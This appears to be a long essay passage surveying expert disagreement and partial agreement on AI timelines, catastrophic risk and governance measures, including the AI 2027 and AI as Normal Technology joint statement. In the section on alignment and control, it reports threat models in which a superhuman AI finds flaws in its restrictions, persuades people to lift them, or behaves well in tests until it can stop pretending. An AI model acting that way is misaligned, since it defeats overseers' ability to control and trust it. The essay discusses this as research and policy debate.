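Another possible explanation for the disagreement is ignorance. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of belief. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool. They expect future systems to have no goals of their own, believe people can always switch them off, and consider talk of catastrophe overstated. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Experts in the first cluster also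 wanted to build AGI sooner than those in the second, so beliefs about AI were linked to preferences about action, at least on the question of pace.

Many of the experts did not know basic AI safety terms. Only 21% had a fair knowledge of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Of those who knew about *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

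The adversarial collaboration is strong evidence that unfamiliarity with the arguments does not fully explain the disagreement. Its sceptics spent 80 hours on it and could summarise the case for concern well, but they barely changed their views. Field also gave each expert one of four short readings, three of which warned about advanced technology, and found no clear effect on their views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the survey's correlations are also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to learn such terms. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in safety may have been the most likely to reply.

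The survey found one apparent consensus, with 77% of the experts agreeing that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The consensus is nominal and commits no one to any particular action, because "concerned" could mean anything from reading a paper to halting a project.

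### Timelines in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a much larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

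The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and expected it in 2047. Superforecasters made up most of the sceptical group in 2023, but they now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do.

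The comparison with 2023 is loose because those are different people answering a different question. A better test comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question twice, about nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell from 0.36 to 0.17. This belief convergence happened because both groups raised their expectations and the more cautious group raised them further.

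Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The panel's experts may still be underestimating progress. In spring 2026, they predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

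Some individuals have moved much further. Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts in the 2022 tournament had expected this in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. In autumn 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million reward.

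The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask deep questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the Millennium problem without either ability, and that AI research depends on them even less. Developers mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, which they can measure, and they have made most of their progress without much new theory.

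However, faster research would not necessarily lead to an explosion, where each improvement makes the next easier to find and years of progress fit into months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) questioned Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. They mainly disagree about whether an explosion would happen if AI systems improved AI research while the supply of chips and data stayed roughly fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to justify more than a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

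| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 2027 |

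Part of the spread in the table comes from differences between the events being forecast. Full automation of AI research, for example, could come well before AI replaces every other kind of worker. Even so, the people with the longest timelines have shortened them. In 2023 the typical sceptic could place a world run by AI in the 25th century. Erdil, who takes the sceptic's role in the 2026 discussion, expects full automation within about 14 years. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are still more than a decade apart, which is enough to determine whether a chip-tracking system that takes ten years to build would be ready in time.

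### Catastrophe in 2026

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe have not narrowed to a comparable degree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the expert panel's answers from May and June. It uses the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical work by 2030.

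An expert who came to share Patel's timelines would therefore have reason to raise their estimate of catastrophe, perhaps severalfold, and to support some measures that had not seemed worthwhile. Shorter timelines can raise these estimates without bringing them closer together, because people disagree about how dangerous rapid progress would be. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gives a 50% chance that things end disastrously if companies press ahead as fast as they can. That is five times the panel's figure for rapid progress, though "disastrously" may cover more than mass death.

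Different definitions don't explain every gap between forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, with the 2% chance the experts gave of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Extinction is the more extreme outcome, so if the forecasts differed only in their definitions, Amodei's number should be lower.

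As in 2023, people agree more about lesser harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The panel's forecasters also agreed that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves society less time to adapt. But they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

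Erdil and Kokotajlo have a similar dispute. They disagree about timelines, about how AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink humans would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. A solved Millennium problem is good evidence about when such systems might arrive but very little evidence about how they would behave.

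## Expert agreement on safety practices, 2021 to 2023

Forecasts of catastrophe have stayed far apart since 2022, but over much the same period experts have come to seem almost unanimous about what AI companies should do. In 2021, by contrast, Luke Muehlhauser, who led grants on AI governance at the funder Open Philanthropy, saw "very little consensus" on which policy goals would do more good than harm, and suspected that agreement on other basic questions had shrunk. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with others who had worked on the subject for years.

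These people had more in common than the two sides of the adversarial collaboration. They worked in *longtermist* AI governance, which gives great weight to the far future, and they took existential risk from AI seriously. But they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would make a catastrophe less likely, and about whether anyone could reliably align a superhuman system built with methods like today's. Someone who cannot answer the first question does not know whether a measure that changes the pace of AI would raise or lower the risk (sign uncertainty). The group's shared values and concern had not produced agreement on action. Muehlhauser considered the confusion about goals one of the main reasons that Open Philanthropy could not find enough good projects to fund.

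### Twelve goals for US policy

Two years later, in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote that much had changed and listed a dozen goals that he thought would reduce existential risk. Five concern chips and the models trained on them: export controls on the most powerful models, security features on advanced chips, tracking of those chips and licensing of large clusters, licences to develop frontier models, and ways to shut down large clusters quickly. Two would require developers to protect their models from theft and submit them to safety testing, some of it by an independent auditor. Two would fund research, one on alignment and evaluation and the other on defensive information security. The last three would require reports of AI incidents, clarify developers' liability for harm, and let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

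Muehlhauser called the ideas on the list his own guesses and said that many experts opposed each one. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, rejected several of them within days. Muehlhauser added that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny or was ready to put into effect, and that they could prove harmful even if he was right about the general situation.

The case for the list also depends on a forecast. Muehlhauser thinks that the US generally regulates too much and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. He makes an exception for AI because, by his account, half the experts see a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Under the threshold rule, he thinks regulation has large drawbacks but accepts them because p is high. Someone who shared his view of regulation but put the risk at 0.1% could consistently reject most of the list.

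Muehlhauser was still unsure whether some policies would do more good than harm. He left subsidies for American chip factories and AI research off his list, though he had weakly supported them a year earlier. By April 2023 he weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring advanced AI sooner, and he said that more analysis could change his mind again. The list shows that one influential funder had become more confident about some measures, but not whether the people he had talked to by 2021 had come to agree with him or with one another.

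### Fifty statements in eleven minutes

About a week after the list appeared, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, began a survey that seemed to show much wider agreement. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The experts rated statements about what "AGI labs" should do. The term covered companies trying to build AGI and others doing similar work, such as Microsoft and Meta.

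The survey had 50 statements, 20 of them optional, rated on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which is about 13 seconds per statement if they answered all 50.

On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. All but one of the 50 statements had majority support. Seven had 98% agreement, meaning all but one of the 51 respondents agreed. One of the seven was that labs should run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm. Nobody disagreed with it. *New Survey*, the team's summary of the results for the Centre's website, has "Broad Expert Consensus" in its headline.

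| What labs should do | Mean rating | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 1.9 | 0% |
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | 0% |
| Screen customers before letting them use powerful models | 1.4 | 0% |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe enough | 1.3 | 13.7% |
| Treat a major update like a new model | 1.1 | 13.7% |
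| Let researchers from other labs examine a model before deployment | 0.7 | 15.4% |
| Not deploy models much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 | 16.2% |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.4 | 13.2% |

Open-sourcing a model here means publishing its weights for anyone to download. The statement that drew the most disagreement would stop a company from releasing a model far ahead of its rivals' models, and holding back such a model is a large commercial sacrifice. Even so, more people agreed with the statement than disagreed, and at most eight of the 51 people surveyed disagreed.

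Lab employees, who made up about half the sample, gave the highest ratings overall, with a mean of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. This makes the survey's findings more credible, since the employers of these respondents would bear the burden of the practices.

But lab employees were less supportive of two of the more demanding practices. On average, they gave 1.4 to pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, while everyone else gave 1.9. They gave 0.5 to notifying a government before deployment, compared with 1.0 from civil society and 1.5 from academics. Lab employees were also the most supportive of letting rival labs examine their models, so their support did not consistently fall as the burden on their employers rose. With only 13 respondents each from academia and civil society, none of these differences on single statements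 was statistically significant.

### What the statements left open

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of the statements raised agreement. They defend the abstract wording as "a feature, not a bug", because others can then make the broadly supported practices concrete. This is a reasonable way to begin, and it resembles Sunstein's account of how people write constitutions, but it also means that much of the agreement is nominal.

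Two people can strongly agree that labs should pause "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected" but disagree about when that will happen. A person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% may think that no model will meet that description for decades, while a person who puts it at 20% may think that the next one will. Schuett and colleagues list two related open questions: what labs should do after finding a dangerous capability, and whether they could coordinate a pause.

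Vague wording does not fully explain the agreement, though. The statement on open-sourcing allows a lab to go ahead if it can show that doing so is "sufficiently safe", yet seven people still objected. Screening customers is a fairly definite demand, and nobody who rated it disagreed.

The statements also have no dates. Respondents supported security that would "eventually" match that of intelligence agencies. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 would want labs to start building such defences at once, but someone who expects it in 2060 could wait many years. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have applied the statements to the present and others to the period leading up to AGI.

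During the survey, 21 of the invited experts attended a workshop on how to turn the practices into standards. Participants named their different views on AGI timelines as one of the obstacles. So at least some of these experts expected disagreement about forecasts to make the details harder to settle.

Another gap is that the survey covered what labs should do, and a person can want a company to adopt a practice without wanting a law that requires it. Testing, information security and incident reporting appear both on Muehlhauser's list and among the 50 statements. His list also includes licences for frontier models, but the closest statement was milder. It called for registering large training runs with a government, and it scored 1.1. No statement covered chip tracking, export controls or legal liability.

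The survey included no direct question about whether slower progress would be safer. The experts could have agreed about most of the 50 practices and still been as divided on that question as Muehlhauser had found the field in 2021. The two findings therefore do not measure a change of opinion, because they come from different questions and partly from different people.

### The missing forecasts

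The survey collected only two facts about respondents' backgrounds, their gender and where they worked. It had no questions about the probability of catastrophe or the date of AGI, so it cannot show that people with different forecasts support the same practices. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can match them to forecasts the respondents have published elsewhere.

The respondents' forecasts may not have differed much. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and say that their selection was probably biased towards experts they knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. The list also includes Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, whose writing set out the strategic picture behind the twelve goals. The survey is therefore not wholly independent evidence that others had come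 to support such goals.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had two reviewers assess the survey. Both rated it highly and thought it useful for policy, but the first asked whether the sample came disproportionately from people "already aligned with AGI safety priorities". This reviewer also objected that respondents could agree with the statements in principle without facing any trade-off, such as outside audits significantly delaying a product.

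The second reviewer noted that some of the statements came from what labs were already doing, so lab employees may have been approving of their own practices. That could partly explain why they gave the highest ratings. But respondents also agreed that labs should have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee (1.4 each), and as far as Schuett and colleagues could tell from public information, no lab had either.

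An earlier survey, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, did collect forecasts. The think tank ran it in October and November 2022 at Open Philanthropy's request, contacting 229 people who knew about longtermist AI governance, of whom 107 replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals. They also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

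Those answers could show whether people with forecasts of 5% and 50% would fund the same things, which the 2023 survey cannot show. But Rethink Priorities did not publish the results openly and offered a summary on request. The comparison would also leave out anyone who had never taken longtermist concerns seriously. The Rethink Priorities survey also came before the release of ChatGPT, which, according to a member of the team, was one of several events that greatly changed the work to be done.

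### More specific measures, and more varied experts

The survey in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) described its measures in more detail. Of the 303 experts approached, 76 completed the questionnaire. The respondents included specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Each rated how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk.

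One measure is a more specific version of the 2023 statement about pausing. A regulator or another third party sets limits on risk or capability, and the company prepares to stop development and deployment immediately if a model crosses one. Depending on the risk, between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that this would work.

Support was higher for independent audits before deployment (62–87%) and for sharing reports of incidents and near misses (70–91%). Support for audits was well below the 98% found in 2023. But respondents in 2023 judged whether labs should commission audits, while those in the later survey judged whether audits would reduce particular risks, so the difference does not measure the effect of clearer wording.

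The range of experts is more encouraging. About 38% of them worked on AI safety and 18% on discrimination and bias, two fields whose members often worry about different things. Uuk and colleagues report especially strong consensus across the groups on audits, incident reporting and pre-deployment risk assessments. Almost two-thirds of respondents included audits among the ten measures they would combine. However, a person's field is only a rough guide to their forecasts, and industry supplied 7.9% of the replies, less than half its share of the invitations.

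Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Respondents were in effect estimating how much risk each measure would remove under favourable conditions, without having to weigh its cost. The researchers therefore warn that agreement in their survey does not mean support for adopting a measure.

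Field compares the views of industry professionals and AI safety researchers on a five-point scale of agreement. Industry professionals averaged 3.57 for the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while safety researchers averaged 1.57. But both groups disagreed with the claim that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, with similar averages of 1.86 in industry and 2.14 among safety researchers.

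People with nearly opposite views of the danger from AGI can approve of safety work in general while disagreeing about when to build AGI. Fewer than one in ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, so the averages for that group come from only a few people.

### Forecasts and red lines in 2026

Some newer surveys have the opposite fault and report forecasts without saying what the experts would do about them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MIT-led study of 272 experts, covers 24 risks. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a resulting catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, above 10%. Several of these estimates stayed at 10% or more even when the experts allowed for "pragmatic mitigations". These estimates of the remaining danger don't show which measures the experts would support.

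Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, describe a similar exercise by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Only 5% of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. But 46% thought only a few actors would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. Inspecting every frontier developer is much easier if there are only a few, so experts who agree that governance is failing may still want quite different remedies.

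Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners on their forecasts and policy views. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers ranging from 15% to 75%.

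The same people were asked about possible *red lines*, uses of AI that should be off limits.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| A human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not autonomously control nuclear command systems | 89% |
| No autonomous military action | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
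| No use of AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

These totals do not separate the optimists from the pessimists, but for two of the red lines they imply a minimum level of support in each group. About a quarter of the respondents put the chance of losing control at 15% or less, and another quarter put it at 75% or more. Only 4% failed to endorse the first red line. Assuming everyone answered both questions, at least 84% of each group endorsed it, because even if all of the 4% were in one group, 21 of that group's 25 percentage points would remain. The same calculation gives a minimum of 56% for the second red line. It gives no minimum for the other five, because at least a quarter of all respondents did not support each of them.

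This is better evidence of action convergence than the 2023 survey, because it involves a definite rule and people whose forecasts are known to differ widely. However, the rule would require little change, since American policy already keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions. People may also support it because they fear an accidental war, whatever they think about losing control of AI.

The respondents were deeply split on how much catastrophic risk was acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that the more urgent question may be which actions to rule out "regardless of the odds". Under the threshold rule, that approach works for red lines with very small downsides. A ban on autonomous cyber operations could have large downsides, because human approval takes time and 59% of respondents named speed of response as one of the main gaps in defending against AI threats. If everyone answered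 both questions, at least a quarter of respondents both named that gap and supported the ban.

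## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Most of the expert surveys did not match people's forecasts to the measures they supported. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, allows a closer comparison in a smaller group. Six people who disagree publicly about the future of AI signed its list of predictions and policies. Three of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes vastly superhuman by the end of 2027. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity did. The sixth, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, brought the group together.

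### Rapid takeoff or slow diffusion

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI 2027* that superhuman AI would have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They expect this because they think AI will take over AI research. Lifland told Lawfare that the first step is a system as good as the best human programmer, but much faster and cheaper, which would make researchers considerably more productive. The researchers would then build better AI, which would do still more of the research. In the AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario, companies have AI at the level of human experts in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the year.

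The dates in AI 2027 were never a consensus among its writers. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that they accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for detail, and that the scenario's overall pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole factories around it, and the benefits took nearly 40 years to show in productivity statistics. AlphaZero, a game-playing program,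 mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely release early versions onto the roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more capable AI leads to a loss of control only if it also gains power, and that people decide how much power to give it. They think a company is unlikely to trust a system with important decisions if the system has failed at minor ones. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could help settle whether it is.

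*AI as Normal Technology* gives no p(doom), arguing that neither past events nor any precise model can support one. The threshold rule therefore cannot be used to decide which measures the paper should favor. Instead, the paper urges policymakers to choose measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This is close to requiring that measures be *robust across worldviews*, meaning better than doing nothing under every worldview considered.

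### What the six authors predict

The essay grew out of a two-day workshop that Carlini, Larsen and Kapoor attended in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. Participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a draft based on conversations there and elsewhere, and his co-authors revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

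The failed search for disagreement is good evidence that the overlap is real. But the essay itself was meant to record common ground, so its authors had little reason to mention measures they disagreed on. Two of the five people who wrote *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean, did not take part.

Two of the shared predictions depend on the definition of "strong AGI", which the group uses for AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Before strong AGI, they expect AI to behave like a normal technology. When it automates one task, people move to others, and the remaining tasks limit the speed of the whole process. They also expect that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. Both sides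 can accept this conditional prediction even if they disagree about whether strong AGI will arrive that soon.

They also agree that AI could outscore the best humans on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they would draw different conclusions if it did. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are a poor guide to how well AI does real work, and they expect humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think some benchmarks are important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

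The group's firmest forecast is that in early 2029, strong AGI will probably not have arrived, humans will still be doing most jobs, and AI will be unable to discover new science independently. No one in the group would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accepted the 2029 forecast "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033. When they published *AI 2027* seven months earlier, the dates were 2028, 2031 and 2031. So part of the common ground existed because one side's forecasts had recently moved closer to the other's.

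The last prediction is that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. The two sides disagree enormously about how much more it could matter.

### What they want governments and companies to do

The group presents its policies as sensible whichever worldview is right. They vary in how much they specify.

| Shared policy | What the group specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in alignment research | Work on reading models' reasoning, studying their internals and supervising them | How much to spend |
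| Keep AI from controlling critical systems autonomously | Data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies, government decisions | Whether this could change for safer systems |
| Require transparency and independent auditing | Regular safety evaluations during and after training, safety reports, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | What happens after a bad audit |
| Build expertise in government | Tracking AI, evaluating models, coordinating defences | What powers officials should have |
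| Let AI spread through the economy | Generally good, but not as fast as possible | Which uses should wait |
| Watch for secret, rapid progress | Quick disclosure of capabilities, safety methods and incidents | What to do if it is found |

The auditing proposal is fairly close to substantive agreement, because it states who should evaluate the systems and when. Agreement on the last policy is mostly nominal. All six authors think an explosion of AI capabilities inside a secretive company could be catastrophic, but someone who expects superintelligence to follow might want to halt the work, while someone who expects other bottlenecks to slow progress might only want the work made public.

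Of the three measures people most often cite as common ground in AI strategy, the list includes only model testing, in its proposals for audits and government evaluation. It omits compute governance and the security of model weights.

A measure's absence from the joint statement doesn't imply that anyone opposed it. Narayanan and Kapoor do oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI from spreading, which probably explains why the statement omits the stronger forms of compute governance. The absence of weight security is harder to explain. Their 2025 essay lists the theft of model weights among the shocks that society should prepare for, which doesn't imply that companies should leave the weights unprotected.

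Narayanan and Kapoor had already recommended much of the list. "AI as Normal Technology" described research on AI risks, transparency requirements, technical expertise in government, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers as "no regret" measures, which would help whatever happened with AI. On these points, the joint essay mainly showed that people with much shorter timelines agreed. The joint essay went further on alignment, to which Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier given only a very limited role.

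Most of the measures are also a small burden compared with delaying a model or stopping its training, so we can infer little about how worried a person is from their support. But these endorsers' support is more informative than that of the respondents in the 2023 survey of AGI labs, because the endorsers had defended their opposing worldviews at length before they agreed.

### Alignment and other means of control

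AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agree that nobody has solved alignment, that evaluations often miss misaligned behavior, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Both support controls that would work even if alignment failed, but they disagree about how long such controls can last.

Narayanan and Kapoor would borrow many of them from ordinary engineering. An AI system could have access only to the data and tools its task requires. Automatic cut-offs could stop it when it crosses a safety limit, and people could monitor it and reverse its actions. In 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

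Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that such controls help with weaker systems but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A system much more capable than its supervisors might find a flaw in the restrictions or talk someone into lifting them. It might also behave well in every test until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an important engineering problem, but they think defenders have the advantage because they can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

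One crux is whether AI can become much better than people at persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they admit that their case for control is stronger if this prediction is right. Alexander replied that evolution had no particular reason to make humans as good as possible at tasks like this. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes mostly from tools, so the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI. That answer is more convincing when people have time to consult their tools than when a single employee is deciding whether to trust a message.

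This does not make their agreement on alignment research spurious in Mongin's sense, because either side could adopt the other's forecast and still want the research, though probably not the same amount. Alignment is a useful extra defence even if other controls are enough, and it is essential if they fail.

The ban on autonomous control of critical systems is less secure, because the group applies it to current AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI one day, once it has been rigorously proven to be aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep controlling AI and deciding how to use it. If someone produced that proof, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen might want to lift the ban before Narayanan and Kapoor did, even though they now worry more about AI.

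### Whether there is a middle ground

Two months before the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter that it is surprisingly hard to find a middle ground between the two worldviews. Each is a connected account of how technology affects society, so a person who combines parts of both may contradict themselves. They added that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

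"AI as Normal Technology" made a similar argument about policy. If AI is a normal technology, making powerful models widely available spreads the means of defence and prevents a few companies from gaining too much power. If superintelligence is coming, the same policy could release something nobody can control. Restricting AI to a few developers would reduce that risk, but it would concentrate power and limit who has the means of defence. The essay concluded that a compromise between the two policies was unlikely to work.

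The joint statement is consistent with rejecting a middle ground, because both sides fully support the policies on its shared list. A compromise would instead ask each side to accept part of a policy it considers harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made an exception for measures such as transparency, which they thought would help under either worldview. The newsletter post that rejected a middle ground also announced the joint statement and described common ground on policy as more important than agreement in beliefs.

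But they overstate how difficult a middle position is. In the same post, they say their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can consistently accept one set and reject the other. The writer Derek Thompson did this in 2026. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to him, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Thompson agrees that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers justify restrictions on what companies can release. These views are consistent because, as the reply points out, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

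A policymaker can also be unsure which worldview is correct and give some weight to each as a whole, without mixing their parts. Averaging two people's complete forecasts likewise keeps each person's beliefs together. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody has good grounds for choosing the weights. That objection is reasonable, but it concerns the evidence for a middle position, which could still be consistent.

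### What changed in 2026

Events soon cast doubt on the group's forecast about new science. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model, working autonomously, disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry related to a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. One of the mathematicians who verified the result called the problem arguably the best known in the field, according to *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bauschard (2026) recounts in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that in the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computational complexity five hours apart.

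If mathematics counts as science, AI did within about six months what all six authors had thought it would be unable to do in early 2029. The geometry result is the clearest counterexample, because the work on the Riemann hypothesis involved a human working with Claude. People with opposing worldviews made the same mistake, so their agreement was not a sign that the forecast was reliable.

A narrower version of the forecast, limited to results that are hard to verify, has done better. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Mathematics may also make AI look more broadly capable than it is, because proofs are unusually easy to check and Erdős's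 problems have become what Quanta Magazine calls "a central proving ground" for technology companies. Still, the joint essay's forecast covered new science in general, with no exception for easily verified results.

Narayanan and Kapoor had little reason to abandon their worldview over this. In 2025 they wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it, because the worldview is about how slowly AI's effects spread, however fast AI's capabilities improve. A year of rapid progress in mathematics is therefore a weak test of whether their policy views would survive a change in their forecasts. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintains that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates the research that improves it. He was still making the case in October,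 on the Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

They now pay more attention to recursive self-improvement, though. In 2025 they explained that they said little about it because obstacles outside the technology would keep it from producing superintelligence. A year later, measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement was first on the research agenda of STABL, the organisation they founded with Rishi Bommasani.

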